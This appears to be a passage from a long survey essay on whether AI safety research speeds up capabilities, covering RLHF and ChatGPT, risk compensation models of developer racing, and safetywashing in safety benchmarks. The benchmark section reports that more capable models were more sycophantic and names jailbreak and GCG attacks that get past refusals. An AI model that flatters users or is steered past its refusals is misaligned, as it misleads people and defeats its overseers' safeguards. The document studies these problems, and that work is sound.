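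OpenAI's own test counts against the claim about imitation. Raters preferred InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter model trained only by imitation 73% of the time. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) found that models trained on rankings beat imitators on tasks where quality is a matter of degree, such as summarization, but that there was little difference where an answer is simply right or wrong. Their experiment tested how well models could tell good answers from bad ones, which is only one part of RLHF.

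Even so, imitation accounted for some of the improvement. Raters preferred the imitation-only model to GPT-3, even when GPT-3 was given a carefully written prompt. One developer who commented on Christiano's post had used OpenAI's models most days for a year, and found the step from the original GPT-3 to text-davinci-002 larger than the step from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003. Another commenter found ChatGPT far better at dialogue than text-davinci-002. Neither comparison isolates the effect of RLHF, because text-davinci-002 also had a newer underlying model than GPT-3 and had already been trained using human ratings.

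The strongest critic in the comments argued that the average answer was the wrong thing to compare. He said that earlier chatbots had embarrassed their owners and that RLHF gave companies finer control over what a chatbot would say. As evidence he pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved aggressively towards users in early 2023 and was rumoured to have been trained without RLHF. Another commenter answered that Microsoft had probably just trained it badly, because it repeated itself in ways that text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA, also trained without RLHF, did not. If the critic is right, RLHF removed a commercial obstacle by making models safer in the everyday sense, and tests of average quality would miss most of its effect on the race.

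This is the easiest of the four premises to check. A developer could train two assistants from the same model, one with RLHF and one by imitation, spend equally on human data for each, and expose both to hostile users. The comparison would show how far imitation falls short, but not whether a slightly worse ChatGPT would have been just as popular. Christiano thinks it would have been, and attributes ChatGPT's success mainly to training for conversation, easy access, and a public that hadn't noticed how good language models had become.

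### Would others have done it anyway?

The basic idea was not OpenAI's alone. Christiano and colleagues cite a long line of earlier research on learning from human ratings and rankings, and say their algorithm follows the same basic approach as a 2012 paper. They made that approach work with modern neural networks. By 2019 several groups had also used human feedback to train dialogue and translation systems. Bai and colleagues note that Google trained LaMDA on human ratings too, but with supervised learning instead of reinforcement learning.

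The critic replied that no other laboratory focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He excluded Anthropic because many of its staff came from OpenAI. DeepMind is a partial counterexample. Its GopherCite system used human feedback by early 2022, but Irving had moved there from OpenAI. So the idea was widely known, but the people who made it work on large language models were closely connected.

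Christiano's candidate for a replacement is John Schulman, whose OpenAI team he credits with building ChatGPT. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and turned to language models after GPT-3's success, so Christiano expects Schulman would have done RLHF or something equally good. The critic doubts this because Schulman was also motivated by safety and might have avoided RLHF if someone had persuaded him that it would speed up commercialisation.

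Conjecture objects more broadly that competition only makes a field efficient when enough informed people are looking for improvements, and that few researchers worked at the leading edge of AI before ChatGPT. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user asks a model to write out its reasoning before answering. Conjecture says a small group around the text game AI Dungeon knew the technique for years before it spread. Christiano answers that it spread once models were good enough to benefit from it, and that the delay had almost no effect on progress.

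In response to Christiano's defence, another commenter argued that safety researchers deserve no credit for RLHF if others would have developed it anyway, and are responsible for the acceleration if others would not have. Christiano replied that the main effect of most research is to make something happen sooner or in a different way. This answers the claim that the work achieved nothing, but an earlier safety benefit may come with an earlier capability gain, and any estimate of the months gained has to include both.

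Christiano argues that OpenAI's safety researchers worked on RLHF before it mattered commercially, and that companies would have adopted it once it did. He thinks the early work therefore gave safety researchers a head start on harder problems but brought products forward very little. The head start may have been less useful than he hoped. He expected more advanced methods to begin working with a smaller version of GPT-3, and says he was off by a factor of about 100. He considers this the best argument that the early work had little impact, since researchers could have waited for larger models and spent the time on something else.

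Nobody can observe when a rival would have succeeded in building an RLHF system if OpenAI had never published. Historians could establish who was working on what, and companies' internal plans might show whether a rival was about to build one.

### Did safety researchers have only a small effect?

In the comments on Conjecture's post, Christiano estimates the harm by multiplying three numbers. He supposes that 1–10% of AI researchers work on existential safety (preventing AI from causing human extinction or a similar catastrophe). He also supposes that each of them, if they ignore side effects, speeds up capabilities about 10% as much as a person working on capabilities directly, and that a month of faster capabilities does ten times as much harm as a month of faster safety research does good. The result is harm equal to 1–10% of the benefit from safety work, and after further corrections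 he settles on about 1%.

The disagreement is mostly about the second number. Christiano says others in the safety community seem to put it closer to 100%, and often seem to assume that good alignment work has ten times the effect of ordinary capabilities work.

| Effect on capabilities, relative to a capabilities researcher | Harm as a share of the safety benefit |
|---|---|
| 10% (Christiano's guess) | 1–10% |
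| 100% | 10–100% |
| 1,000% | 100–1,000% |

Surveys can estimate how many people work on safety, but the other two inputs are judgements. A field-wide average is also a poor guide to RLHF, which critics chose because they think it had an unusually large effect. The InstructGPT results make that plausible, since RLHF took little extra computing power and improved raters' assessments of the model's output more than a hundredfold increase in model size did. Christiano accepts that the details of a particular case can justify departing from the average, but says most of his critics haven't examined those details realistically.

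Conjecture adds that small accelerations accumulate if every safety researcher excuses their own. This is a fair warning against treating each project as negligible, but it doesn't refute Christiano's calculation, which already includes the acceleration from the whole field.

### Did later safety work need it?

Several proposals for supervising more capable AI use the same components as RLHF, especially a model that learns to predict expensive human judgements. In "debate", for example, AI systems argue opposing sides to help a person judge a question they couldn't answer alone. Christiano thinks that researchers need to build the basic method before they can study how it fails, and that warnings about its flaws persuade few people if nobody has tried it.

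It is easy to confirm that later safety methods build on RLHF. Process supervision, for instance, also trains a grader on human judgements, and that work raised capabilities as well. Methods that build on RLHF can therefore contribute to both safety and capabilities. Whether they will keep very capable systems safe is unknown, and Christiano concedes that most of the benefits he claims for RLHF disappear if the whole approach is unworkable.

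RLHF may also have given safety researchers a reason to want larger models. Askell and colleagues, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, wrote in 2021 that researchers once had an excuse for not tackling alignment directly, because no capable general-purpose AI existed to study, but that large language models had removed that excuse. Christiano recalls that his colleagues had to build substantial infrastructure for scaling and working with language models while OpenAI was developing GPT-2.

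Neither statement shows that anyone built larger models in order to study RLHF. When a commenter claimed that GPT began as an alignment strategy, Christiano replied that Alec Radford had introduced that kind of training at OpenAI for unrelated reasons, and the commenter checked and withdrew the claim. But Christiano also thinks the stronger criticism of safety researchers is that they helped to train large language models at all, which was deliberate capabilities work that defending RLHF does not excuse.

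### How much sooner?

Developing RLHF a year earlier would bring powerful AI forward by a full year only if all other progress had been waiting for it. Making chips, building data centres and hiring staff also take time, and imitation learning would have supplied part of the gain without RLHF. As an invented example, if RLHF provided 30% of the improvement in chatbots and 10% of AI progress depended on how good chatbots were, powerful AI would arrive 12 × 0.3 × 0.1 months sooner, or about 11 days. If those figures were 80% and 50%, it would arrive almost five months sooner.

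Conjecture argues that early gains compound, and illustrates this with an exponential curve on which a small push upwards brings a lethal AI much nearer. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher who has worked at DeepMind, objected that the "small" push on the graph equals a third to a half of the progress left before catastrophe. He also pointed out that a one-off gain on an exponential curve saves only the time the field would have needed to make the same gain. If capabilities double every year and a discovery adds 10% at once, every later threshold arrives about seven weeks early, whether it is five years away or fifteen.

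Shah is right about that curve, but the result assumes a constant growth rate. A discovery that attracts investors and new competitors may also raise the rate. A growth rate 1% higher would bring a threshold ten years away about five weeks closer, and one twenty years away about ten weeks closer. ChatGPT's effect on rivals therefore matters more than its technical novelty.

Christiano expects the opposite. He thinks that making AI look a year more advanced today would bring dangerous AI only about half a year nearer, because progress also depends on growing investment, better computing and newly trained staff, which all take time. If safety researchers can do twice as much in a year close to the danger as in a year now, the lost half-year would not reduce the total safety work done. He still judged faster progress in 2023 probably harmful on balance. A commenter from AI Impacts, a research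 group, reported preliminary data on past technologies in which a large advance had no visible effect on the later rate of progress. That would count against both Christiano's slowdown and a lasting speed-up, but the dataset was small and the group had done no rigorous statistics.

The estimates for ChatGPT itself come from an exchange under Christiano's post in early 2023. The critic guessed that ChatGPT's effect was equivalent to $10 billion of extra investment in AI, because it set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's value. Christiano at first found this unreasonable, but said he could probably agree once it was clear that the critic was counting total AI investment of $200–500 billion a year, which made $10 billion an increase of 2–5%.

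They still disagreed about what the money would do. Christiano estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. The critic estimated eight to sixteen weeks, because he thought this money would go more directly into building powerful AI than most investment does, and he saw a small chance that ChatGPT had profoundly changed the race. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, or at least four to eight weeks. Christiano attributes much less to RLHF because he thinks a chatbot trained on good dialogues would have had almost the same reception.

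All of these figures are guesses that the two men made within months of ChatGPT's release. Researchers could improve on them by comparing Google's and Microsoft's budgets and plans from before and after November 2022, if the companies opened their records. The critic worried even more about the number of competitors than about the weeks. He considered Google and Microsoft less careful than the laboratories then in the lead, and expected the two companies' commitment to AI to make regulation harder. Another commenter thought large companies might welcome regulation that burdened their smaller rivals.

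## Risk compensation: how safer methods can make developers go faster

Risk compensation means taking more risk because a precaution has made each step safer, as when a driver puts on a seatbelt and then drives faster. Safety research can speed up a race in this way even if it doesn't make any model more capable, because a developer with a safer method may do something it had been avoiding.

Suppose a company has a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, and a filter that misses one dangerous request in ten. The company lets only vetted customers use the model. They make 10 dangerous requests a month, and the model answers one. Outside researchers then invent a filter that misses one request in a hundred, and the company opens the model to everyone. The public makes 1,000 dangerous requests a month, and the model answers ten. The model now gives ten times as many dangerous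 answers, even though the filter is ten times better and the model is no more capable.

If the work on the filter had also taught engineers how to make the model better at biology, that would be a capability externality, and researchers could look for it by testing the model before and after the work. Such tests can't detect risk compensation, which outsiders could identify only if they knew why the company widened access.

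Risk compensation also differs from the safety tax, which is what a developer gives up to make a system safer. In the example, the tax includes the sales the company lost while it kept the public out. Research that lowers the tax makes it easier to be cautious, while risk compensation comes from research that makes a bold step less dangerous and therefore more attractive.

### A developer choosing its speed

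Imagine a developer that chooses a speed *v* between 0 (stopped) and 1 (as fast as it can go). Speed brings a gain of *Bv*. It also brings a chance of an accident, (1 − *s*)*v*²/2, where *s* is the quality of the available safety methods, from 0 to 1. An accident costs the developer *L*, so its expected payoff is

*Bv* − *L*(1 − *s*)*v*²/2

Going slightly faster adds *B* to the gain and *L*(1 − *s*)*v* to the expected loss. The developer therefore speeds up until the two are equal, at *v* = *B*/(*L*(1 − *s*)), or until it reaches full speed.

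Let *B* be a fifth of *L*. With no safety methods, the developer picks a speed of 0.2 and runs a 2% risk. Methods with a quality of 0.5 halve the risk at any speed, so the developer doubles its speed. Doubling the speed quadruples the risk, so even with the safer methods the risk rises to 4%. At a quality of 0.8, the developer reaches full speed and the risk peaks at 10%. After that it can't go any faster, so further improvements reduce the risk. The quality has to pass 0.96 before the risk is lower than it was with no safety methods.

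The developer has good reason to take the extra risk. When *s* rises from 0 to 0.5, the risk doubles, but so does the developer's expected payoff. People who would suffer from the accident but don't share the gains are worse off.

The result depends on how fast the gains from speed diminish. If the gain is *B* ln *v*, going from 0.1 to 0.2 is worth as much as going from 0.5 to 1. The developer then picks the square root of *B*/(*L*(1 − *s*)), and the risk stays at *B*/(2*L*), or 10%, until it reaches full speed. If the gains flatten even faster, as with −*B*/*v*, safer methods reduce the risk from the start. (Both formulas give negative numbers below full speed, but only the differences between speeds matter.)

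| Quality of safety methods (*s*) | Risk if the gain is *Bv* | Risk if the gain is *B* ln *v* | Risk if the gain is −*B*/*v* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 10% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 4% | 10% | 14% |
| 0.8 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.98 | 1% | 1% | 1% |

A developer with a rival close behind may gain as much from the last increase in speed as from the first. Its situation resembles the first column of risks. A developer whose customers are already satisfied is closer to the last column.

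### Is anyone holding back?

A developer can speed up only if it was going below full speed. If *B* equalled *L* in the first version of the model, the developer would go at full speed even without safety methods and run a 50% risk. Every improvement in those methods would then make it safer, and it could not offset the gain by going faster.

*Notes on risk compensation*, a post on the EA Forum, has a similar model with one developer. The developer chooses how capable an AI to deploy, *C*, after other people have done *S* units of safety work. Everyone survives with probability e^(−*C*/*S*), and survival is worth *C* + *k* to the developer, where *k* is the value of a world without AI compared with a catastrophe. The developer's best choice is *C* = *S* − *k*, or no AI if that is negative. If *k* is 0, the chance of survival is 37% however much safety work people do. If *k* is 1 and people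 do one unit of safety work, the developer deploys no AI and survival is certain. The chance of survival falls to 61% with two units and 47% with four.

These results are extreme because the model sets no upper limit on the value of more capable AI. With a limit, safety work first raises the risk and then lowers it. Aviation probably followed that path. Hardly anyone would board an airliner that crashed as often as the first prototypes, so early safety improvements made mass air travel possible, which led to more crashes. Later improvements made each flight far safer, and passengers had little to gain from flying more recklessly.

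A commenter objected that AI developers weren't showing "meaningful restraint", so safety work would have its full effect. The post's author largely agreed that this was true at the time, but expected restraint to become more common once AI offered enormous benefits along with large risks. By late November 2026 there was at least one example, when Anthropic postponed pre-training its next flagship model by six weeks. A company that delays training because of the danger might resume sooner if someone made training safer.

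The commenter also pointed out that much safety research both reduces danger and informs developers about it. If developers disagree about the risk, the most optimistic one is likely to go ahead. Research that narrows this disagreement could therefore prevent a disaster even if every developer responds to safer methods by going faster.

Mistaken confidence has the opposite effect. In the worked model with a gain of *Bv*, a developer that believes its methods have a quality of 0.8 goes at full speed and expects a 10% risk. If the true quality is 0.5, the actual risk is 25%. Had the developer known the true quality, it would have chosen a speed with a 4% risk.

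Partial safety work can create this kind of confidence by removing the failures that would have warned people. A company can't sell a cleaning robot that sometimes injures children. Suppose researchers fix the fault, the robot sells well, and the company builds a much more capable successor. If AI failures worsen gradually, what the researchers learned will help with the successor too. But if a dangerous failure appears suddenly at a higher level of capability, the fix has mainly helped the company reach that level. This argument is strongest when the underlying problem is hard and executives don't realise it.

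### What rivals change

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of precaution *p* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *p* wins. Its AI works with probability *p* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − η, where η is the enmity between the teams. When η is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

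If nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, each team chooses *p* = μ/(η*n*), where *n* is the number of teams, up to a maximum of 1. If μ and η are both 1, two teams run a 50% risk of disaster and five run an 80% risk. Halving the enmity between the two teams removes the risk.

This model has no term for the quality of safety methods, but it can easily include a lower safety tax. If precautions cost half as much performance, a team's score becomes *c* − *p*/2. That ranks the teams in the same order as 2*c* − *p*, so halving the tax has the same effect as doubling μ. For two teams at maximum enmity, the formulas give these risks:

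| What each team knows | Risk of disaster | Risk after halving the safety tax |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 67% | 33% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 67% | 42% |

Cheaper precautions reduce the winner's risk in every row. They can't backfire here because that risk depends only on how careful the winner chose to be, and every team chooses to be more careful when precautions are cheaper.

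The model assumes that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. If one state leads by *d* after subtracting its precautions, it wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*md*)), where *m* measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when *m* is 1, 73% when it is 10, and 99% when it is 50.

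More decisive races are generally more dangerous, because giving up a little safety is then more likely to win the race. Decisiveness also determines whether it is safer for rivals to know each other's capabilities. A state that learns it is far behind may give up, which lets the leader be careful, but two states that learn they are level may both cut precautions. In one example with high enmity, public knowledge makes the race safer when decisiveness (*m*) is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is higher. Both states do best when neither knows even its own capability, because neither can then tell whether cutting corners would benefit it.

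Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate decisiveness with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists still published important results. By 1942 the Americans could forecast how long a bomb would take to build. They spent heavily on the project and later went ahead with the first test, although the physicist Edward Teller had feared it might ignite the atmosphere. The example fits the theory, but the United States had also entered the war in the meantime, which alone would explain much of the urgency.

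### When better methods raise the total risk

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), studies what happens when a dangerous technology becomes somewhat safer. In its model, two states learn about the technology over time. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. Deploying the powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning, but it also raises the chance of a disaster, which would hurt its rival as well. A state that waits long enough masters the technology and can deploy it without danger, but its rival may win in the meantime.

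In their example with low enmity, one state starts ahead and the weaker version carries a 5% risk of disaster each time a state deploys it. If the powerful version carries a 22% risk, both states wait at first, and if the laggard catches up, they deploy only the weaker version. Working through the model with these numbers gives an overall risk of about 4%. If safety research cuts the powerful version's risk to 16%, both states immediately deploy the most powerful version they can, and the overall risk rises to about 17%. Even cutting the powerful version's risk to 5% would leave the overall risk at about 5%, slightly higher than before the research.

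For this to happen, the states must have been holding back from the powerful version, and the improvement must be large enough to change their minds but too small to make deployment safe. Stafford and colleagues prove that such a reversal exists for evenly matched states when the weaker version is fairly safe and moderately effective. Their computations suggest that it also exists when one state is ahead, and their results still hold with more than two competitors.

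Bitter rivals are more likely to be deploying the powerful version already, so making it safer is more likely to help. Safety research is more likely to backfire between moderately hostile states, because they are more likely to be holding the powerful version back and safer methods could lead them to deploy it. In the model, reducing enmity itself never increases the risk.

Stafford and colleagues give fully autonomous weapons as a possible example. Major militaries had refrained from fielding them for fear of terrible mistakes, and a partial improvement in safety might convince governments that the weapons were safe enough. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes make a less powerful version safer instead, to give states a reason to prefer it. But they don't claim that safety research on powerful weapons is always harmful.

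Other modellers think an outright increase in risk is unlikely. Modeling Cooperation, a group that worked with Trager on a related model, explains in *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* that competition can cancel the whole benefit of a safety breakthrough. But total risk rises only if the improvement applies at every level of performance and the race follows one particular formula for choosing the winner, a combination the group considers "highly unlikely to apply in practice". In the model by Stafford and colleagues, risk can increase for a different reason. Developers have only a few versions of the technology to choose from, so a small change in danger can cause a big jump in behaviour. Real developers have many intermediate options, such as releasing a model to some customers first, which would probably make the jump smaller.

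### Uneven adoption

An argument made in 2026 doesn't require any developer to become bolder. It supposes that safety researchers keep recommending new safeguards while the law leaves developers free to ignore them, and it has four premises:

1. Developers with more capable AI improve it faster, because they attract more investment and can use their own models for research.
2. Developers with stricter safety standards progress more slowly than reckless ones.
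3. Reckless developers are more likely to cause a catastrophe.
4. Without regulation, cautious developers adopt more of the new safeguards than reckless ones do.

Each new safeguard therefore slows cautious developers and lets reckless rivals pull ahead, and their lead then grows by itself. The leading developer may end up being more reckless than if the research had never been done. The proposed remedy is to spend more on policy work so that every developer has to meet the same standards.

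To see how large the effect must be to raise the average risk, suppose two developers are equally likely to lead. A cautious leader would have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe and a reckless one a 10% chance, so the average risk is 6%. A new safeguard halves the risk for whoever adopts it, but only the cautious developer does. If the cautious developer's chance of leading then falls from 50% to 30%, the average risk rises to 7.3%. If it falls only to 45%, the average risk stays at about 6%. If regulation makes both developers adopt the safeguard and they remain equally likely to lead, the average risk drops to 3%.

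Much therefore depends on how far caution slows a developer. Tests take time and computing power, engineers have to retrain models that fail, and a developer may turn down profitable contracts. Proponents cite Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department, after which the government designated the company a supply chain risk, a label meant to keep federal contractors from using its products. Yet Anthropic's reputation for safety has helped it win business customers, and it was almost level with OpenAI in late 2026. Even a reckless developer has a reason to adopt a safeguard that also improves the product, as RLHF did.

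The argument is strongest against research that recommends additional checks. Research that makes existing checks cheaper helps the developers that already run them, which are mostly the cautious ones. A cautious developer may also become less careful if it falls behind. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a developer that is behind takes more risk than it would if it were level with the leader, provided it badly wants to win and has a decent chance of doing so with less advanced technology.

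*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), which models how the price of computing power affects capability races, found that subsidizing the more safety-conscious developers to help them keep up doesn't reliably improve safety unless they are much more safety-conscious than their competitors.

### Fixed budgets and fixed risks

The main reply to all these arguments is that most developers will give up only so much for safety, so they can be safer if each method requires them to give up less. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a developer that shares safety researchers' concerns but faces a careless rival a year behind. The developer can't take every precaution, so it picks those that reduce risk the most for what it has to give up. If researchers give it a monitoring system that slows it by 1% instead of 10%, it can give up the other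 9% of its speed for further precautions.

Whether safer methods make a developer go faster depends on what the developer holds fixed. One with a fixed safety budget uses better methods to become safer, while one with a fixed limit on acceptable risk uses them to move faster, because it proceeds as soon as the danger falls below the limit. Anthropic's abandoned pledge to pause if its safeguards fell short resembled a fixed limit, since better safeguards would have allowed development to continue. Such a rule still has value because it stops a developer whose safeguards are inadequate, but under it safety research mainly changes how soon the developer can continue.

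Redwood Research also warns that the idea of a budget no longer applies when a company adopts safeguards to satisfy employees, regulators or the public. The company will then choose the least burdensome measures that satisfy them, which may do little for safety. Researchers then have to consider whether outsiders can understand a method and verify that the company uses it. Even a method that is easy to adopt may go unused if nobody asks for it.

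*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing leaves less time for safety research. If developers would normally spend 12 months at each level of capability and a race doubles their speed, researchers get only 6 months with the models at each level before more dangerous ones replace them. They will do less safety work in that time unless their number or productivity doubles. Competition also encourages companies to move staff, and the AI systems that assist them, from safety to capabilities.

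Some safety research loses its value in a race even if researchers have time to do it, because finding out that a model is dangerous helps only if its developer is able and willing to stop. On this view, the main problem is the pressure to race, and opposing safety research would leave that pressure in place. But risk compensation is also more harmful on this view, because a method that persuades developers to go faster leaves less time for everyone working on the next method.

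### Evidence from roads, racetracks and AI companies

The best-known evidence comes from cars. *Notes on risk compensation* cites a 1975 study by the economist Sam Peltzman, who concluded that drivers had largely offset the safety improvements of the time by driving more dangerously. It also cites two studies of NASCAR, the American stock car racing series, from 2007 and 2010, and describes the evidence for a large effect in NASCAR as especially strong. The theory predicts a large effect there because racing drivers gain a lot from extra speed and have rivals close behind.

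Modeling Cooperation gives seatbelts and bicycle helmets as examples of the more common result, in which people take more risks but lose only part of the safety benefit. A commuter saves only a few minutes by driving recklessly, so there is soon little more to gain from speed.

AI developers have close rivals, as racing drivers do, but a driver who takes more risk is likely to be in the crash, while most victims of an AI disaster would be outsiders. Modeling Cooperation expects compensation to be stronger for new technologies because of this difference and the lack of regulation. On the other hand, a company's decisions pass through committees, lawyers and safety teams, who may be more deliberate than someone behind a wheel. The road studies show that the effect can be large, but because of these differences they can't be used to estimate its size for AI.

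*Notes on risk compensation* gives RLHF as a possible example of risk compensation by AI developers. By making models more reliable, RLHF may have made companies comfortable releasing more capable ones. But it also made the models more useful, so companies had a commercial reason to release them even if they never thought about risk.

The two motives are somewhat easier to tell apart in Anthropic's paired models, Claude Fable 5.2 and the restricted Claude Mythos 5.2. Fable's extra safeguards do not make it more capable, but they determine who can buy it. Whether they also increase the total danger depends on how much misuse gets past them and whether Anthropic would have released the model to the public without them.

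## Safetywashing: capability gains reported as safety gains

When a company releases a more capable model, it often publishes test scores suggesting that the model is also safer. Some of those scores rise because the model is more capable. Safetywashing means presenting something as safety progress when it improves safety no more than it improves other properties. For example, a company might train a larger model, find that it repeats fewer myths, and announce a safety advance, although any larger model would probably repeat fewer myths.

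### How the word changed its meaning

Adam Scholl proposed the word in a 2022 forum post, *Safetywashing*. He modelled it on greenwashing, in which companies misleadingly present themselves or their products as good for the environment. His example of greenwashing was the oil company Chevron's two-acre butterfly preserve in California. According to a book he cites, Chevron spent little on the butterflies and many millions on television advertisements about them.

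Scholl expected more safetywashing as alignment research attracted money and attention. He pointed to a new company's claim that training models to use every API (an interface through which programs control other programs) was the "safest path to general intelligence". Scholl guessed that the project did more harm than good, but he knew it only from the company's website. He accepted that greenwashing can be sincere and even slightly useful, like hotel signs that ask guests to reuse their towels. One reader remembered hearing "safety-washing" often while working on AI ethics in 2018, so Scholl may have popularised the word rather than coined it.

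Dan Hendrycks replied under the post that his group had introduced a questionnaire for researchers who claim that a paper reduces existential risk. He later contributed the idea for the 2024 paper by Ren and colleagues, which gave "safetywashing" a narrower meaning. Scholl meant the way people portray themselves and their projects, including in slogans and mission statements. Ren and colleagues mean techniques that people mistake for safety research even though they don't improve safety disproportionately. Critics can test whether a technique fits this definition without knowing anyone's motives, but the definition excludes misleading slogans with no technique behind them. The causes that Ren and colleagues name include publicity, grant applications, and a habit of treating anything a safety team publishes as safety research.

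### How to measure the overlap

Ren and colleagues wanted to know which safety benchmarks a developer could improve on just by building a more capable model. They started with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, including mathematics, medical questions and common sense. They rescaled the scores on each test to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that tests with more widely spread scores wouldn't count for more.

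They then combined each model's 12 scores into a single capabilities score. They weighted the tests using the first principal component, which is the set of weights that makes the combined scores differ as much as possible from model to model. The capabilities scores ranged from −7.56 for a very small Qwen model to 4.85 for one of Mistral's largest.

This single score accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the table. That is about what one would expect when most tests favour the same models. If *k* tests all have the same correlation *r* with one another, the first component accounts for

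(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*

of the variation. The 12 tests had an average correlation of 0.675, and the formula then gives 70.2%. A co-author who posts as adamk defended the method in the comments on adamk, Ren and colleagues' *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (2024), a summary of the paper. He said it gives more weight to tests that distinguish models better, but suspected that a plain average would lead to very similar conclusions.

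The last step compares the models' order on the capabilities score with their order on a safety benchmark, using Spearman's rank correlation. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and there are *n* models with no ties, the correlation is

1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here are five invented models and two invented safety benchmarks, with 1 as the best rank:

| Model | Capability rank | Rank on benchmark A | Rank on benchmark B |
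|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Q | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| R | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| S | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| T | 5 | 4 | 2 |

On benchmark A, only S and T change places, so the squared differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. On benchmark B, the squared differences are 4, 9, 4, 0 and 9, which add up to 26, so the correlation is 1 − 156/120 = −0.3. A company could expect any more capable model to score better on A. On B, greater capability would not be enough to raise the score and might even lower it slightly.

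Ren and colleagues write these correlations as percentages, so 0.9 becomes 90%, and treat anything below 40% as low. For comparison, scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American university admission tests, have a correlation of 81.5%.

### What the 2024 tests found

Around half of the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues examined correlated highly with capabilities. In the table, a positive correlation means that more capable models did better on the safety benchmark. The chat models were openly available ones such as Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, so the figures describe older models that developers have long since surpassed.

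| Benchmark | What a high score means | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| ANLI | It draws correct inferences from sentences chosen to fool older models | 81.5% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions in multiple-choice questions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It answers well in conversation, as judged by another model | 78.7% |
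| GPQA | It answers graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| GCG attacks | It resists harmful requests with an automatically generated ending | −28.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | It avoids harmful and power-seeking choices in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | It does not just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | It lacks knowledge that could help with biological weapons | −87.5% |

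The benchmarks about ethics gave opposite results. ETHICS tests whether a model recognises what is right, and more capable models know more about that, as about most things. MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test both test how a model behaves. On the sycophancy test, more capable models were more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. The MACHIAVELLI result deserves less weight, because scores hardly differed between models. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge may generally follow capability more closely than tests of behaviour, but warn against relying on that distinction without measuring.

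GPQA is on the list because its designers hoped it would help research on scalable oversight. A model's score on GPQA reflects how much science it knows. An oversight experiment could instead test, for example, whether a person who doesn't know the answer can get it from a stronger model that may be misleading. The 77.7% doesn't show that such experiments are useless. Ren and colleagues reply that the field's existing evaluations don't separate oversight from general ability, and that many of its methods amount to getting better answers to test questions.

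Robustness, which means performing well when someone tries to make a model fail, shows why they distrust arguments made without data. One can argue that a more intelligent model should be harder to fool, or that cleverer defenders face cleverer attackers, and each argument was right about some benchmarks. Scores rose with capability on ANLI and on AdvGLUE, which adds typing errors and misleading rewording to ordinary language tests. AdvGLUE's correlation with capability was 65.5%, close to the 61.7% for the same tests without those changes, so the changes did little to make it a separate measure. But resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, did not improve with capability. Image classifiers followed the same pattern. Their accuracy on naturally confusing photographs had a 97.9% correlation with ordinary accuracy, while the correlation for their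 resistance to deliberate pixel changes was −41.8%.

The WMDP figure is negative almost by design. The benchmark consists of questions about hazardous knowledge, and wrong answers raise a model's safety score, so more knowledgeable models score lower. Ren and colleagues consider this kind of benchmark hard to use for safetywashing because a company can't improve its score by building a more capable model. But a very weak model scores well even if nobody has made it safer.

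### How the scoring method can change the answer

Researchers have at least two ways to score calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Ren and colleagues found that the choice of method determined whether calibration looked separate from accuracy or like another measure of accuracy.

Root mean square (RMS) calibration error compares the model's stated confidence with its actual accuracy at each level of confidence, then squares the gaps, averages them and takes the square root. The Brier score squares the gap between the model's confidence and the outcome of each question (1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one) and averages the results. Lower is better for both. For answers that are simply right or wrong,

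Brier score = average of (*a* − *c*)² + average of *a*(1 − *a*)

where *c* is the stated confidence and *a* is the share of answers that are right at that confidence. The first term is the square of the RMS error. The second term shrinks as accuracy rises towards 100%, even if the model's confidence is no better matched to its accuracy.

Suppose one model is always 60% confident and gets 60% of its answers right. Its RMS calibration error is 0 and its Brier score is 0.24. Another model is always 99% confident and gets 90% right. It is overconfident, with an RMS calibration error of 0.09, but its Brier score is better, at about 0.10.

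Ren and colleagues compared both measures with accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, rather than with the capabilities score. The correlation was 95.5% for the Brier score and 20.1% for RMS error. The correlations were similar for image classifiers, at 98.5% and 15.2%. On a test of physical common sense, RMS error's correlation with accuracy was higher, at 47.9%. That is above the level that Ren and colleagues call low, but far below the Brier score's 99.2%.

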